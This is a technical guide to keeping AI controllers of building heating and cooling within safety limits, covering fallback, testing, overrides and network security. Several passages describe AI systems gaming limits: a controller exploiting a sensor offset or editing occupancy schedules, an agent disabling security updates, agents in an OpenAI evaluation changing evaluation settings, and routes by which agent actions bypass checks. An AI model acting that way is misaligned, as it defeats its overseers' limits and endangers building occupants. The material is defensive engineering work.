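The tolerance in the first row prevents brief excesses from ending AI control several times a day. It suits only comfort limits. For a limit that protects equipment, fallback should start at the first confirmed breach. The check for stale data should also look for readings that never change, because a stuck sensor can keep sending the same value with a new timestamp.

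A watchdog timer in the BMS detects crashes and lost connections. Each time the AI controller has read fresh data and completed a decision, it should add one to a counter in the BMS, and each change restarts the timer. A fixed "I am running" signal wouldn't work, because it would stay on after a crash. The part of the program that makes decisions should update the counter itself, because a separate part may keep counting while the decision-making part is stuck.

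A slow timer uses up safety margin. The server room in the earlier margin calculation could warm by 0.2°C a minute when cooling dropped. If the timer takes 11 minutes and the BMS's correction takes another two, the room could warm by 2.6°C in the meantime. The limit given to the AI controller would then have to be

27 − 0.5 − (0.2 × 13) = 23.9°C

instead of 25.5°C. With one-minute decisions and a three-minute timer, the delay is five minutes and the limit can stay at 25.5°C.

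When a trigger fires, the BMS first blocks new commands from the AI controller, so that a program that had only frozen temporarily cannot resume and overwrite the fallback. The BMS then releases the old commands and reads back each point. If a point has no priority array, a release has no effect, so the BMS has to write the conventional sequence's value to that point.

The handover should usually be gradual. In the invented office, suppose the AI controller's software crashes just after 14:00 with the chilled water at 9°C, while the conventional sequence calls for 7°C:

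| Time | What happens | Chilled-water setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | AI controller completes its last decision | 9.0°C |
| 14:05 and 14:10 | No decision arrives | 9.0°C |
| 14:11 | Watchdog expires; the BMS blocks and releases the AI controller's commands and alerts the operator | 8.5°C |
| 14:16 | The ramp in the BMS continues | 8.0°C |
| 14:21 | The ramp continues | 7.5°C |
| 14:26 | The conventional sequence's value is fully in force | 7.0°C |

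Ramping the setpoint isn't enough if the conventional sequence has been running in the background without controlling the equipment. Its control loops add up past errors, so if the supply air is warmer than the setpoint, a loop that can't move the cooling valve will keep raising its output. If the output reaches 100%, the valve jumps fully open at the handover. Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, which makes the idle loop's output follow the valve's actual position so that the loop starts from there when it takes over.

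Google's design also called for smooth transfers, but speed sometimes matters more. Vigilent, a company that has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008, told Smolaks that its fail-safes ensure full cooling if the AI has a problem. It also says its product has never caused an outage, though this is a supplier's claim. A sound rule for a server room is to raise cooling quickly and reduce it slowly. Even when cooling must rise quickly, the BMS should start large machines one after another, because starting them all at once could trip the electrical supply.

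Falling back to conventional control doesn't fix every fault. If a bad sensor triggered the fallback and the conventional sequence uses the same sensor, the sequence will run on the same bad readings. The BMS then needs another sensor or a fixed safe setting.

### Why "off" is often the wrong fallback

A rough calculation shows how quickly a server room can overheat if the fallback switches off its cooling. Suppose the servers produce 100 kW in a room with 500 m³ of air. That air weighs about 600 kg, and warming it by 1°C takes about 600 kJ. If nothing else absorbed the heat, the air would warm by

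100 kW / 600 kJ per °C ≈ 0.17°C a second

or 10°C a minute. The racks and walls absorb much of the heat, so a real room warms more slowly, but an operator can't count on having long to respond. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) gives overheated equipment and loss of critical services as the dangers of an unreliable cooling policy. It proposes using rule-based control, with its long record of keeping data centres at suitable temperatures, as the reference for a learning controller.

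Full cooling isn't universally safe either. In a humid office, very cold water can make pipes drip, and a fully open outdoor-air damper can freeze a coil in January. Each system therefore needs its own fallback state:

| System | Danger of switching it off | Better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Server-room cooling | Servers overheat | Enough fans and cooling for the full heat load |
| Office air handler in freezing weather | Stale air, and still water freezing in the coil | Minimum outdoor air, with the heating and its pump running |
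| Extract fan during a refrigerant leak | Gas collects near the floor | Fan at full speed |
| Hot-water tank | *Legionella* grows as the water cools | Conventional control at the temperature that health guidance requires |

An interlock can still stop a machine in any of these systems, for example when a freezestat trips. The fallback state applies when the AI controller has failed but the equipment is sound.

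### Letting the AI controller back in

Returning control to the AI controller too early can start a cycle of failures and handovers that wears out equipment and confuses operators. After a short loss of connection, the BMS could return control automatically once the data has been fresh for 30 minutes. A second loss within a day should lock the AI controller out until somebody has investigated. After a broken limit, a person should always decide whether to return control, and only once they know the cause.

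Before that decision, the AI controller should run for an hour, sending its commands to the checker but not to the plant. One proposal every five minutes gives 12 to compare with the conventional sequence. All 12 should pass, and the plant should stay within its limits throughout the hour. If the software restarted at 14:40 after the crash described above, an operator could consider re-enabling it at 15:40.

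After a crash, the AI controller also needs to read the current state of every point it commands, since its own record predates the crash. If the fault was serious, the owner could restrict the controller to narrower operating limits for the first day, which would limit the damage if the repair didn't work.

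## Testing that the limits hold

An AI controller that has crashed can take over again after an hour of good proposals, because engineers have already tested the limits around it. They need much more evidence before it takes over for the first time. Testing starts with desk work and ends on the live plant, so that the cheap, harmless tests catch most of the mistakes.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
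|---|---|---|
| Review of the written limits | Conflicts, missing harms, wrong units | Whether any software enforces the limits |
| Simulation | Behaviour in a year of weather, and in faults too dangerous to create | Effects that the model leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop | Whether the real control devices refuse, release and time out correctly | How this building's rooms and ducts respond |
| Running beside the plant without control | Whether the AI controller's proposals pass the checks on live data | What would have followed from those proposals |
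| Supervised control | Effects on the real plant | Behaviour in rare weather and rare faults |
| Repeat tests in operation | Whether wear, repairs or updates have broken something | Faults that nobody thought to test |

Most of the review is the work described earlier, such as replaying BMS records against the limits and searching for situations with no legal command. For each limit, the reviewers should also write a test that would show it failing. If nobody can write one, as with "avoid excessive cycling", the limit isn't finished.

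### Simulation with BOPTEST

*Building optimization testing framework (BOPTEST) for simulation-based benchmarking of control strategies* (Blum, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) describes a free set of simulated buildings for comparing controllers. Each building has conventional control built in. At every step, the AI controller reads the measurements and can overwrite any setpoints or actuator signals, and the built-in control handles the rest. Running the same period without overwriting anything gives the conventional result for comparison. After a week of warm-up under conventional control, a standard test runs for two weeks, centred on a day such as the one with the peak heating load. The AI controller must not have trained on those two weeks.

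One of the buildings resembles the invented office. *Test Cases*, from the International Building Performance Simulation Association (IBPSA), describes a Chicago office tower with a chiller plant and air handlers that each include a freeze-protection coil. According to IBPSA's *BOPTEST Task1 Outreach* (2025), a November 2025 release added a large office to the set and improved the BACnet interface. An engineer can therefore connect the AI controller and its command checker to a simulated building through the same protocol they will use in the real one.

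BOPTEST's discomfort score adds up the degree-hours outside the comfort range and divides by the number of zones. In the 15-zone Chicago tower, if one zone is 3°C too hot for ten hours, the score is 30/15, or 2 degree-hours per zone, the same as if every zone were 0.2°C too hot for ten hours. Anyone testing limits should download each zone's temperatures and check them separately.

The simulations also leave out some things that matter for limits. In the 2021 demonstration, a predictive controller saved money partly by running a heat pump at full load for shorter periods. Blum and colleagues note that they imposed no minimum run times and modelled no start-up losses, so frequent starts carried no penalty. The sensors also had no noise or bias. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of BOPTEST* shows that later versions can add low, medium or high errors to the weather forecast, but the changes it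 lists don't include sensor faults. An engineer can simulate a sensor fault with a few lines of code that alter a reading on its way to the AI controller. But the built-in control will still receive the true value, so this doesn't test a fault that affects both.

### Testing whether a model responds to commands

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their plants. They tested the neural networks that predicted each command's effects and found that the predictions often did not depend on the commands.

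In one plant's records, two chillers used more energy than one when the cooling load was 200 tons (about 700 kW), but less when it was 800 tons. A network fails the test if it predicts the same energy use for one chiller as for two, even if it fits past data well.

The researchers collected a few dozen relationships of this kind, generated many tests from them and combined the errors into one score:

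score = average over relationships of (average |predicted change − expected change| / scale)

The scale is usually how much the expected change typically varies. A lower score is better, and the score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

A single score is convenient for networks that retrain every day, but it can hide a serious failure. Suppose a network captures 39 of 40 relationships almost perfectly, but its water-temperature predictions don't depend on the chiller setpoint at all. That failure adds only about 0.025 (1/40) to the score, yet the filter for the water-temperature limit no longer works. Each state limit should therefore have its own test and pass mark.

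### What formal checks prove

A simulation covers only the situations that somebody runs, while formal verification is meant to prove a property for every situation in a defined set. Such a proof is hard with a complicated learned controller, so *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) first converts the controller into a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about the room and weather that ends in a setpoint. The method runs the original controller repeatedly on each sampled situation, keeps the most frequent setpoint, and fits a tree to the results.

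Each path through the tree applies to a known range of inputs, so a program can check each one exactly against two rules. The setpoint must be below the room temperature when the room is too warm, and above it when the room is too cold. In tests on a simulated five-zone building in January, the tree for Pittsburgh needed no corrections. The tree for Tucson had 1,646 paths, and 88 of them broke the rule for cold rooms. The method replaced those setpoints with the middle of the comfort range.

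These two rules are action limits, so the proof needs no model of the building, but it can't show that the heating is strong enough to warm the room. The printed algorithm appears to skip any path that covers both comfortable and uncomfortable temperatures, which would leave some paths near the edges of the comfortable range unchecked.

The third rule, a state limit, is that a comfortable room should stay comfortable. The method can only estimate the probability of this, by sampling situations and predicting the next temperature with a learned model. The estimates were 94.6% for Pittsburgh and 95.1% for Tucson. A situation can pass this one-step check and still lead to a breach an hour later, so the paper is wrong to argue that checking one step ahead is equivalent to checking many. If each 15-minute step independently had a 94.6% chance of staying comfortable, the room would have only about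 an 80% chance of staying comfortable for a whole hour.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (August 2026) presents a certificate intended to prove that a neural network obeys a state limit, keeping eight simulated zones in Morocco between 20 and 26°C. The method relies on Lipschitz constants, which cap how much an output can change when an input changes by a given amount. Suppose every zone was at 23°C ten minutes after a state recorded in the simulation. A nearly identical state must lead to nearly the same temperatures, and the constants give the largest possible difference. If the recorded states are close enough together, the method can show that the states between them also lead to temperatures within the limit.

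The largest difference, called the safety buffer, is

r = L_z ε_z + L_o ε_o + L_u L_θ ε_x + L_w ε_w
= 0.372 + 0.277 + 0.332 + 0.016 = 0.997°C

Each ε is the largest distance from a recorded point to its nearest neighbour, and each L is a Lipschitz constant. The first term covers differences in zone temperature, and the second covers the other measurements. The third combines the network's response to a different state (L_θ) with the building's response to a different command (L_u). The last covers outside disturbances.

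The theorem has two conditions. The first is that r must be less than 3°C, half the width of the comfort band. r is 0.997°C, and the paper reports the difference of 2.003°C as the certified safety margin. The second is that every temperature in the recorded data must be at least r inside the band, which means between 20.997 and 25.003°C. The paper's evidence for this is a year of temperatures between 20 and 26°C, which isn't enough because a zone could have fallen to 20.5°C, and then the theorem wouldn't apply.

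The building's constants are also estimates from simulated data, so the true values could be larger. The distances between recorded points can't reveal a region with no records, such as a heatwave hotter than anything in the simulated year. The certified network also differs from the one that produced the paper's main results. That earlier network let at least one zone leave the band in 15.4% of time steps, compared with 46.6% for rule-based control. The researchers retrained it with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort before certifying it. A buyer given such a certificate should ask which version of the controller it covers, and for what model and weather.

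### Hardware in the loop

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real control devices to a simulated building, so that they read simulated sensors and move simulated valves. This lets testers see things that simulation alone can't show, such as how a real BMS controller rounds a number or what it does when someone unplugs a cable.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can test controllers in this way and on real equipment. Its Virtual Cybernetic Building Testbed combines commercial control hardware with a simulated building. NIST's *AI-Optimized Building Controls* describes a process that starts by comparing algorithms with baselines, including Guideline 36, in a simulation calibrated against NIST's laboratory. The most promising algorithms go on to the Intelligent Building Agents Laboratory, which has real chillers, thermal storage and air handlers, because the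 simulation doesn't capture all the transient and random behaviour of equipment.

*Baseline Control Systems in the Intelligent Building Agents Laboratory* (Pertzborn and Veronica, 2021) describes a laboratory that fits into a room of about 680 m³ and emulates the conditions of a large building. It can represent a modern system or an outdated one, but not the self-contained units common in small buildings. Its main advantage is that researchers can repeat the same hot afternoon with a different controller.

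NIST has also developed scripts that test whether a control sequence conforms to Guideline 36. These scripts are useful for an AI project too, because the conventional sequence is the fallback and may have faults. An owner without a laboratory can run most of the tests below by connecting a spare BMS controller to a computer that simulates the plant.

### A test table for the example office

The first tests send commands just inside, at and just beyond each limit. These examples use three limits from the invented office:

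| Limit | Just inside | At the limit | Just beyond | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilled-water setpoint at least 5°C | 5.1°C | 5.0°C | 4.9°C | The first two take effect. The checker refuses the third, logs the reason and leaves the setpoint at 5.0°C |
| Outdoor air at most 3,600 litres a second when it is below 5°C outside | 3,550 | 3,600 | 3,650 | The first two take effect. The checker refuses the third and the flow stays at 3,600 |
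| No occupied room forecast above 26°C in the next hour | Stop the chiller for 30 minutes with the warmest room at 24.9°C (forecast 25.9°C) | The same at 25.0°C (forecast 26.0°C) | The same at 25.1°C (forecast 26.1°C) | The first two go to the operator for approval. The filter refuses the third without asking the operator |

If the chilled water starts at 7°C, the checker will reject 4.9°C because the step is too large, and the test won't show whether the 5°C limit works. The engineer should first lower the setpoint to 5.3°C in permitted steps and leave it there for an hour. The commands exactly at the limit catch the common programming mistake of using "less than" where the envelope specifies "at most".

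The airflow limit also needs a test in which the outdoor temperature changes but nobody sends a new command. At 6°C, the checker accepts a flow of 3,900 litres a second. If the temperature then falls to 4°C, that flow exceeds the limit, and a checker that examines only new commands won't detect the problem. To pass, the checker or the BMS has to reduce the flow to 3,600 litres a second automatically.

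For the room limit, the tests in the table check only whether the filter acts correctly on its forecast. Testing the forecast itself requires actually stopping the chiller on several days, with an operator watching. If the warmest room sometimes ends up 0.3°C warmer than forecast, the filter's limit should be lowered to 25.7°C, because the envelope's existing margin covers only sensor error.

Next come the faults. The times are illustrative.

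| Fault | What the engineer does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck sensor | Freezes the warmest room's reading at 24.0°C during a chiller stop | Within 20 minutes, the BMS flags the reading and returns to the conventional sequence, using another sensor |
| Wrong units in a command | Sends a chilled-water setpoint of 44 | The checker refuses it, the setpoint stays the same and the log shows the error |
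| Wrong units in a reading | Sends the outdoor temperature in Fahrenheit, so that −5°C arrives as 23 | The checker detects a conflict with a second outdoor sensor and applies the cold-weather airflow limit |
| Lost network | Unplugs the AI controller just after it sets the chilled water to 9°C | After 11 minutes, the BMS blocks and releases the AI controller's commands. The setpoint returns to 7°C by at most 0.5°C every five minutes |
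| Delayed message | Holds a command back for 12 minutes, then delivers it | The checker refuses it because it is too old, and the fallback continues |
| Interlock trip | Chills one end of the freezestat's tube while the AI controller requests 3,600 litres a second | The fan stops, the outdoor-air damper closes, the coil's pump runs and the alarm sounds |
| Interlock reset | Lets the tube warm up, waits, then presses the reset button | The fan stays off until the engineer presses the button, then restarts under the conventional sequence |

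The Fahrenheit reading is the hardest of these to catch because 23 is also an ordinary outdoor temperature in Celsius. A range check would accept it, and the checker would then allow far too much freezing air across the coil.

The engineer should test the freezestat on a mild day, when a failure can't damage the coil. The engineer should then repeat the test with the BMS panel off and the fan's switch set to hand (manual), since the interlock has to stop the fan in that state too. All of these tests cover accidental faults, so deliberate tampering needs separate tests.

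### Judging proposals without sending them

The next stage gives the AI controller live readings but blocks its commands. At the plants Luo and colleagues controlled, the software began sending recommendations before a BMS operator flipped the switch that let the plant accept them. Live data also has faults that a simulation lacks. The researchers compiled a checklist of the data problems at their first site, which made the second site much quicker to check.

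Running the AI controller without letting it control the building can't reveal errors that accumulate. Suppose it always requests 50 litres a second less outdoor air than the current flow. While the conventional sequence holds the flow at 3,500, the AI always proposes 3,450, which is harmless. Once in control, it would lower the flow to the ventilation minimum of 3,300 in four decisions, and the fifth would break the limit.

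Someone also has to decide how to grade the proposals. In August 2026, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, published a method for grading a language model's advice to industrial plants. Each proposal has to pass five gates:

1. The record is complete and valid.
2. The evidence is current and consistent with the state of the plant.
3. The model has understood the relevant hazard, or handed the decision to someone else.
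4. The action is within the model's authority and follows procedure.
5. The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

A proposal gets an overall score only if it passes all five gates. That score is a weighted average of its scores for evidence (15%), hazard understanding (15%), admissibility (20%), physical consequences (30%) and usefulness (20%).

With the weighted average alone, a proposal with dangerous consequences but perfect marks for everything else would score 0.70 and beat a safe proposal that scored 0.65 throughout. The gate rule excludes the dangerous proposal from the ranking.

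Two other rules would suit buildings well. The plant's profile or the evaluator sets how far ahead to check an action's consequences, so the model can't choose a period that ends before the harm appears. The method also accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as actions, which avoids rewarding a model for acting on bad data.

The evidence for the method is thin. It covers a chemical reactor and a distillation column, both set up by the same project, and the paper reports no results for any model. Misra and colleagues state that a pass doesn't certify a plant as safe. But the gate rule is sensible even without such results, and it would also fix the problem with averaged model tests.

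### What 30 days without a breach can show

Suppose the AI controller then runs the office for 30 days under supervision, and no room breaks its limit. If the chance of a breach is p on each day and the days are independent, the chance of 30 clean days is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Thirty days without a breach are compatible with breaches on up to about 10% of days, or three a month. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean days, so bringing it below 1% takes about 300 clean days. A single breach in the first 30 days would raise the bound from about 10% to about 15%.

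A supplier could make the result look much better by counting five-minute steps instead. There are 8,640 steps in 30 days, and 3/8,640 is 0.035%. But a day has 288 steps, so a 0.035% chance per step still allows a breach on about 10% of days.

The smaller figure also assumes that the steps are independent, but a room that is too hot at 15:00 will probably still be too hot at 15:05. If a typical breach lasts two hours, or 24 steps, then breaches on 10% of days would put 0.1 × 24/288, or 0.83%, of all steps outside the limit. That is 24 times the supplier's figure.

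Days aren't fully independent either, because hot weather comes in spells. If five neighbouring days provide about as much information as one, 30 days count as six, and the upper bound rises to 39%. Thirty clean days in April are also very weak evidence about August. And if the controller retrains every night, the record covers 30 slightly different controllers.

Any practical trial will produce too few rare faults to be informative, so the deliberate fault tests have to cover those. The supervised period should measure how often ordinary weather and occupancy cause a breach, so it should include hot, cold and mild weeks, even if that means spreading it over a year.

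### Which breaches to report

Degree-hours combine the size of a breach with its duration. A room that is 4°C too hot for half an hour has 2 degree-hours, and so does a room 0.1°C too hot for 20 hours. The first could shut down a server room, while the second would hardly bother anyone. A useful report therefore gives the number of breaches, the largest excess and the longest duration for each limit, and names the worst room. It also needs a rule for what counts as one breach, such as treating two excesses less than 15 minutes apart as the same event. Otherwise, a reading that hovers around the limit could count as dozens of breaches.

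Comparing these figures with the same figures for the conventional sequence shows whether the AI controller has made things worse. Alternating the two by day, as Luo and colleagues did, is a good way to collect the figures, but small differences can easily be due to chance. If the AI controller breaks a limit on 2 days out of 30 and the conventional sequence on 5 out of 30, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 4 times in 10 even if both were equally likely to break the limit.

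The Luo trial left out the two hours after each handover. That is reasonable when measuring energy savings, but a breach report should include those hours, because a bad command may not overheat a room until another controller has taken over. For the same reason, the report should count breaches during fallback. It should also give the number of hours the AI controller was in control.

### Repeating the tests in operation

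A limit that has passed its tests can stop working later, for example if a technician replaces a sensor with one that reports in different units or a BMS update resets a priority level. After a change like that, the engineer should repeat the tests for every limit that uses the affected part. The engineer should also repeat the simulation and model tests after a change to the AI controller, and the whole test table after a change to the checker. The interlocks need their yearly trip test even if nothing has changed.

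Nobody can repeat all of this by hand for a controller that retrains every night. A new version should go into service only if it passes the automatic tests. If it fails one, the previous day's version should stay in control until an engineer has found out why it failed.

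## Keeping the limits from being bypassed or weakened

Passing a test shows that a limit worked on the day of the test. After that, it protects the building only if every command still goes through it and the readings it relies on are still right. Four things can undermine it:

| Cause | Sign | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI controller saves energy by a route that the limits don't cover | Every limit holds, but complaints, humidity or some other unlimited quantity gets worse | A second measurement of the harm, and no write access to anything that decides when a limit applies |
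| Staff leave an override in place | A value at the operator's priority level is weeks old | A named owner and an expiry date for every override |
| An intruder sends commands or edits the limits | The plant changes with no matching entry in the checker's log | One write path, separate credentials and a divided network |
| Sensors, plant or software change gradually | Two sensors that should agree drift apart, or forecasts keep missing in the same direction | Regular comparison, calibration and retesting |

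The records usually suggest where to look first. Suppose the outdoor-air damper is further open than it should be. If the checker's log contains the command, the AI controller sent it. If the command is at the operator's priority level, a person probably sent it. If neither is the case, the cause may be an intruder, a program that nobody listed or a worn damper.

### Obeying a limit without serving its purpose

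Software can meet its goal as written but defeat the purpose behind it, which engineers call specification gaming. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cybersecurity agencies, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

The invented office has a similar weak point, because its ventilation minimum applies only while the building is occupied. If the AI controller can write to the occupancy schedule, it can mark the building as empty at four in the afternoon and then cut the outdoor air without breaking any limit. A learning controller can pick up this behavior by trial and error, without any ill intent, because it reduces energy use.

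The AI controller should therefore be able to read, but not write, every point that switches a limit on or off or changes the readings the limit is checked against. These points include occupancy, operating mode and sensor calibration offsets. Before the controller goes live, an engineer should ask how it could use the least energy while obeying each limit exactly, and block any method that would do harm.

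In July 2026, five agents in an OpenAI evaluation ran commands on the company's research computers and changed evaluation settings, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026).

### The chiller set to 47°F

In the 2022 trial, one chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the common pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. Warmer water takes less energy to produce, so the AI controller set the chiller to 47°F, which raised the pipe reading from 43°F to 45°F.

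This obeyed the limit as written, which required only that the highest reading from the pipe sensor stay at or below 45°F. But the purpose of the limit was to keep the water cold, and two sensors that disagree by 2°F can't show which of them is wrong:

| Faulty sensor | True water temperature with the chiller set to 45°F | True water temperature with the chiller set to 47°F |
|---|---|---|
| The chiller's reads 2°F high | 43°F | 45°F |
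| The chiller's reads 1°F high and the pipe's 1°F low | 44°F | 46°F |
| The pipe's reads 2°F low | 45°F | 47°F |

The two readings are the same in every row. In the first row, the controller only recovered some wasted energy. In the last, the plant was already exactly at its limit, and the controller ran it 2°F too warm. Coils with warmer water remove less moisture, so the rooms would have become more humid without triggering an alarm.

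A conventional sequence with a fixed setpoint of 45°F would have kept the water within the limit in all three cases. An optimiser is more exposed to sensor errors because it pushes readings towards their limits, which removes any accidental margin.

Repairing the sensor can also cause a breach. Suppose the chiller's sensor was the faulty one and a technician corrects it overnight, so that a setpoint of 47°F now produces water at 47°F. The networks in the trial retrained every day on all the data so far, about 10,000 examples a month, and each day added fewer than 300. After a month, the first day with the corrected sensor would make up only about 3% of the training data, so the controller might keep setting 47°F for some time. The technician should report every recalibration, and the owner should cap the setpoint at 45°F until the forecasts are accurate again.

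Luo and colleagues used a simple check that would suit most plants. When only one chiller is running, all the water in the common pipe comes from it, so the two sensors should nearly agree. They may still differ slightly after calibration because they sit in different places. If the average difference exceeds 1°F over an hour, the BMS could raise an alarm and apply the limit to the higher reading:

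max(pipe reading, chiller reading) ≤ 45°F

This holds the chiller's setpoint at 45°F until a technician has compared both sensors with a reference thermometer. If the chiller's sensor is the faulty one, the building will have wasted a little energy for a few days.

### Overrides that nobody removes

Suppose that in October a technician sets the office's outdoor air to 3,900 litres a second at priority level 8, to clear paint fumes, and then forgets about it. The flow does no harm in mild weather. In December the temperature falls below 5°C, and the coil limit of 3,600 takes effect. The checker commands a lower flow at the AI controller's level, 12, but the technician's command takes precedence, leaving only the freezestat to protect the coil.

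Every override needs a short record of the value, who set it, the reason, an expiry date and who decides what happens on that date. Only a person should release an override, so the expiry date triggers a reminder instead of releasing the override automatically. If nobody responds, the reminder should go to the facilities manager and repeat every day.

People will sometimes skip the record, but on devices that store a command time for each priority level, the BMS can still work out the age of every operator command and print a weekly list with the oldest first. The list should also include bypassed interlocks and any limits that have been suspended, for example by a wildfire mode that shuts off outdoor air. A wire across a freezestat's terminals doesn't appear in any software, so the technician has to write it down and hang a tag on the panel.

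When operators repeatedly override the same point, such as one valve every Monday morning, the AI controller or one of its limits is probably wrong for those conditions. Reminding the operators not to override it won't fix the problem.

### Keeping intruders away from the limits

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises US organisations on cyberattacks, dealt with many AI-driven intrusions in 2026, some at critical infrastructure organisations. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), attackers using AI tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and at more organisations. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

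Government auditors found that US federal agencies had not taken the required steps to secure their operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment, according to *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026). Hackers targeted such systems in attacks on the water sector in the summer of 2026.

The most useful defence for an AI controller is a single write path, in which only the command checker can write to the plant on the AI's behalf. The AI's computer sends proposals to the checker, and a firewall blocks that computer from every device on the BMS network. An intruder who takes over the AI's computer can then do only what the limits allow the AI to do. The intruder could still make rooms stuffy and run up high bills, but could not run a chiller without water.

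The checker can protect the limits only if it runs on a different computer from the AI controller and uses different credentials. The AI controller's key should only allow it to send proposals to the checker. The checker needs its own key for the BMS, and each operator and outside technician needs a personal account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers steal keys that organisations share between agents or never change. They also describe how intruders who act through a trusted agent leave log entries that look legitimate. Separate keys don't prevent this, but they help operators identify which account to shut off.

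The AI controller should be able to read its limits but not edit them. The checker stores the master copy, and the AI's account has no permission to change it. Every hour, the checker can also compute a fingerprint of the file (a short code that changes if any character does) and compare it with a fingerprint stored elsewhere. If the two differ and nobody has approved a change, the checker should block the AI controller and alert the operator.

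Network separation keeps an intruder on the office network from reaching the plant. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which covers building automation, advises against linking the two networks' login systems, because one stolen office password could then give access to both. It also recommends that each zone be able to run without outside connections, so a building's conventional control sequence should keep working without an internet connection.

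Authentication on the BMS network also makes the limits harder to bypass. In an ordinary BACnet system, a device generally accepts a command from any machine that can reach it, because the message carries no proof of who sent it. BACnet Secure Connect, a newer version of the protocol, encrypts the traffic and requires every device to present a digital certificate from an authority that the site trusts, so a laptop without one can't join the network.

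A Secure Connect certificate identifies a device but doesn't show that its commands are sensible, so an intruder who controls a certified computer can still send harmful commands. Older devices usually connect through a router, and Secure Connect doesn't protect the wiring behind it. If the checker's certificate expires, the checker drops off the network and the building falls back to conventional control, so renewal dates belong in the maintenance calendar.

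Finally, the checker and the BMS should each send their log entries immediately to a separate computer, where neither the AI controller nor the operators can edit them. Software on that computer can match each change made at the AI controller's priority level with an entry in the checker's log. A change with no matching entry means that something other than the checker is writing to the plant.

### Measuring which commands are checked

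Owners often don't know about a second route to the plant until they look for one. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) describes a method for finding such routes, designed for language-model agents in ordinary business software. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a request to a tool, a direct network connection, or a task that a scheduler runs later. A control "checks" an action that passes through it. An action is "bypassed" if it takes effect without passing through any control, and "prevented" if something else, such as a firewall, blocks it.

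What a control can check depends on where it sits:

| Position of the control | Paths it always checks, out of 15 | Paths blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway for tool requests sent over the network | 1 | 0 |
| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | 1 |
| A gateway that also handles local tools, with direct connections blocked | 3 | 1 |
| Inside the software that runs the agent | 5 | 0 |
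| The kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 | 0 |

The remaining paths either bypass the control or may do so, depending on the installation. Most of the products Toyoda and colleagues classified are in positions where they check few paths.

The researchers then tested real controls with 15 actions covering four of the paths. A script replayed the actions, so no language model took part. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared each control's log with that record.

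One test combined a gateway with the agent software's own permission checks. These controls checked all seven tool requests, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections, took effect unchecked. A kernel-level control checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool requests.

The action neither arrangement checked was a message sent over UDP, a simple network protocol. Ordinary BACnet/IP also uses UDP, so a command sent straight from an agent to a chiller might have bypassed both. In the test, blocking direct connections at the network stopped both direct network actions. For a building, this suggests the firewall matters more than a second layer of checks inside the AI's software.

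The results measure the controls' coverage but not their quality. A control can check a dangerous command and still approve it because its rule is badly written. For the other 11 paths, Toyoda and colleagues rely on analysis alone.

An engineer can run the same kind of test in a building, first listing every route through which the AI controller or its supplier could affect the plant. The engineer then sends a harmless command through each route to a spare BMS point with no equipment attached, reads the point with a separate tool and compares the result with the checker's log. Toyoda and colleagues begin each run with an action that the control must refuse, and start measuring only once the refusal appears in the log. This is worth copying because, if the checker had never started, every route would look like a bypass.

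In the invented office, the first test might give these results:

| Route | First result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal sent through the checker | Checked | None needed |
| Message from the AI's computer straight to a BMS device | Bypassed | Block it at the firewall |
| New entry in the BMS's weekly schedule | Bypassed | Remove the AI controller's write access to schedules |
| Supplier's remote-support connection | Bypassed | Keep it closed, and open it on request for a named person |
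| Proposal held in a queue for an hour | Checked only on arrival | Check it again just before sending it |

After the repairs, the engineer repeats the test. Blocking four routes out of five isn't enough, because a faulty program or an intruder can still bypass the limits through the fifth.

### Slow changes in sensors, plant and software

A sensor can drift for months without any single reading looking wrong. The office allows 0.5°C for sensor error in its room limit. If a sensor drifts by 0.05°C a month, it uses up that margin in ten months, before a yearly calibration would correct it. Comparing weekly averages of night-time readings from neighbouring sensors, when the rooms are empty and temperatures are steady, would reveal the drift earlier.

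Changes in the plant show up as forecast errors. If the rooms warm slightly faster than predicted every week, a chiller may be losing capacity as deposits build up. The predictive filter's margin then shrinks even though its settings stay the same. An engineer should track the average forecast error with its sign, because errors consistently in one direction use up margin, while random errors largely cancel out.

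Software changes are more abrupt but easier to miss. During Luo and colleagues' three-month trials, engineers several times changed the program that reads the AI controller's choices and sends commands to the equipment. Each change could leave out a limit or convert a unit incorrectly. Suppliers should have to announce each change in advance so that the owner can plan a retest.

### What the agencies advise

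CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate led nine agencies from seven countries in writing *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which they released on 3 December 2025. The guidance is voluntary and intended for critical infrastructure, but its definition of operational technology includes building management systems.

The agencies ask owners to consider first whether an established, simpler technology would do the job. When it announced the document, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) said more firmly that owners should add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. For an office whose conventional sequence has never been properly tuned, that could mean tuning it before buying an AI controller.

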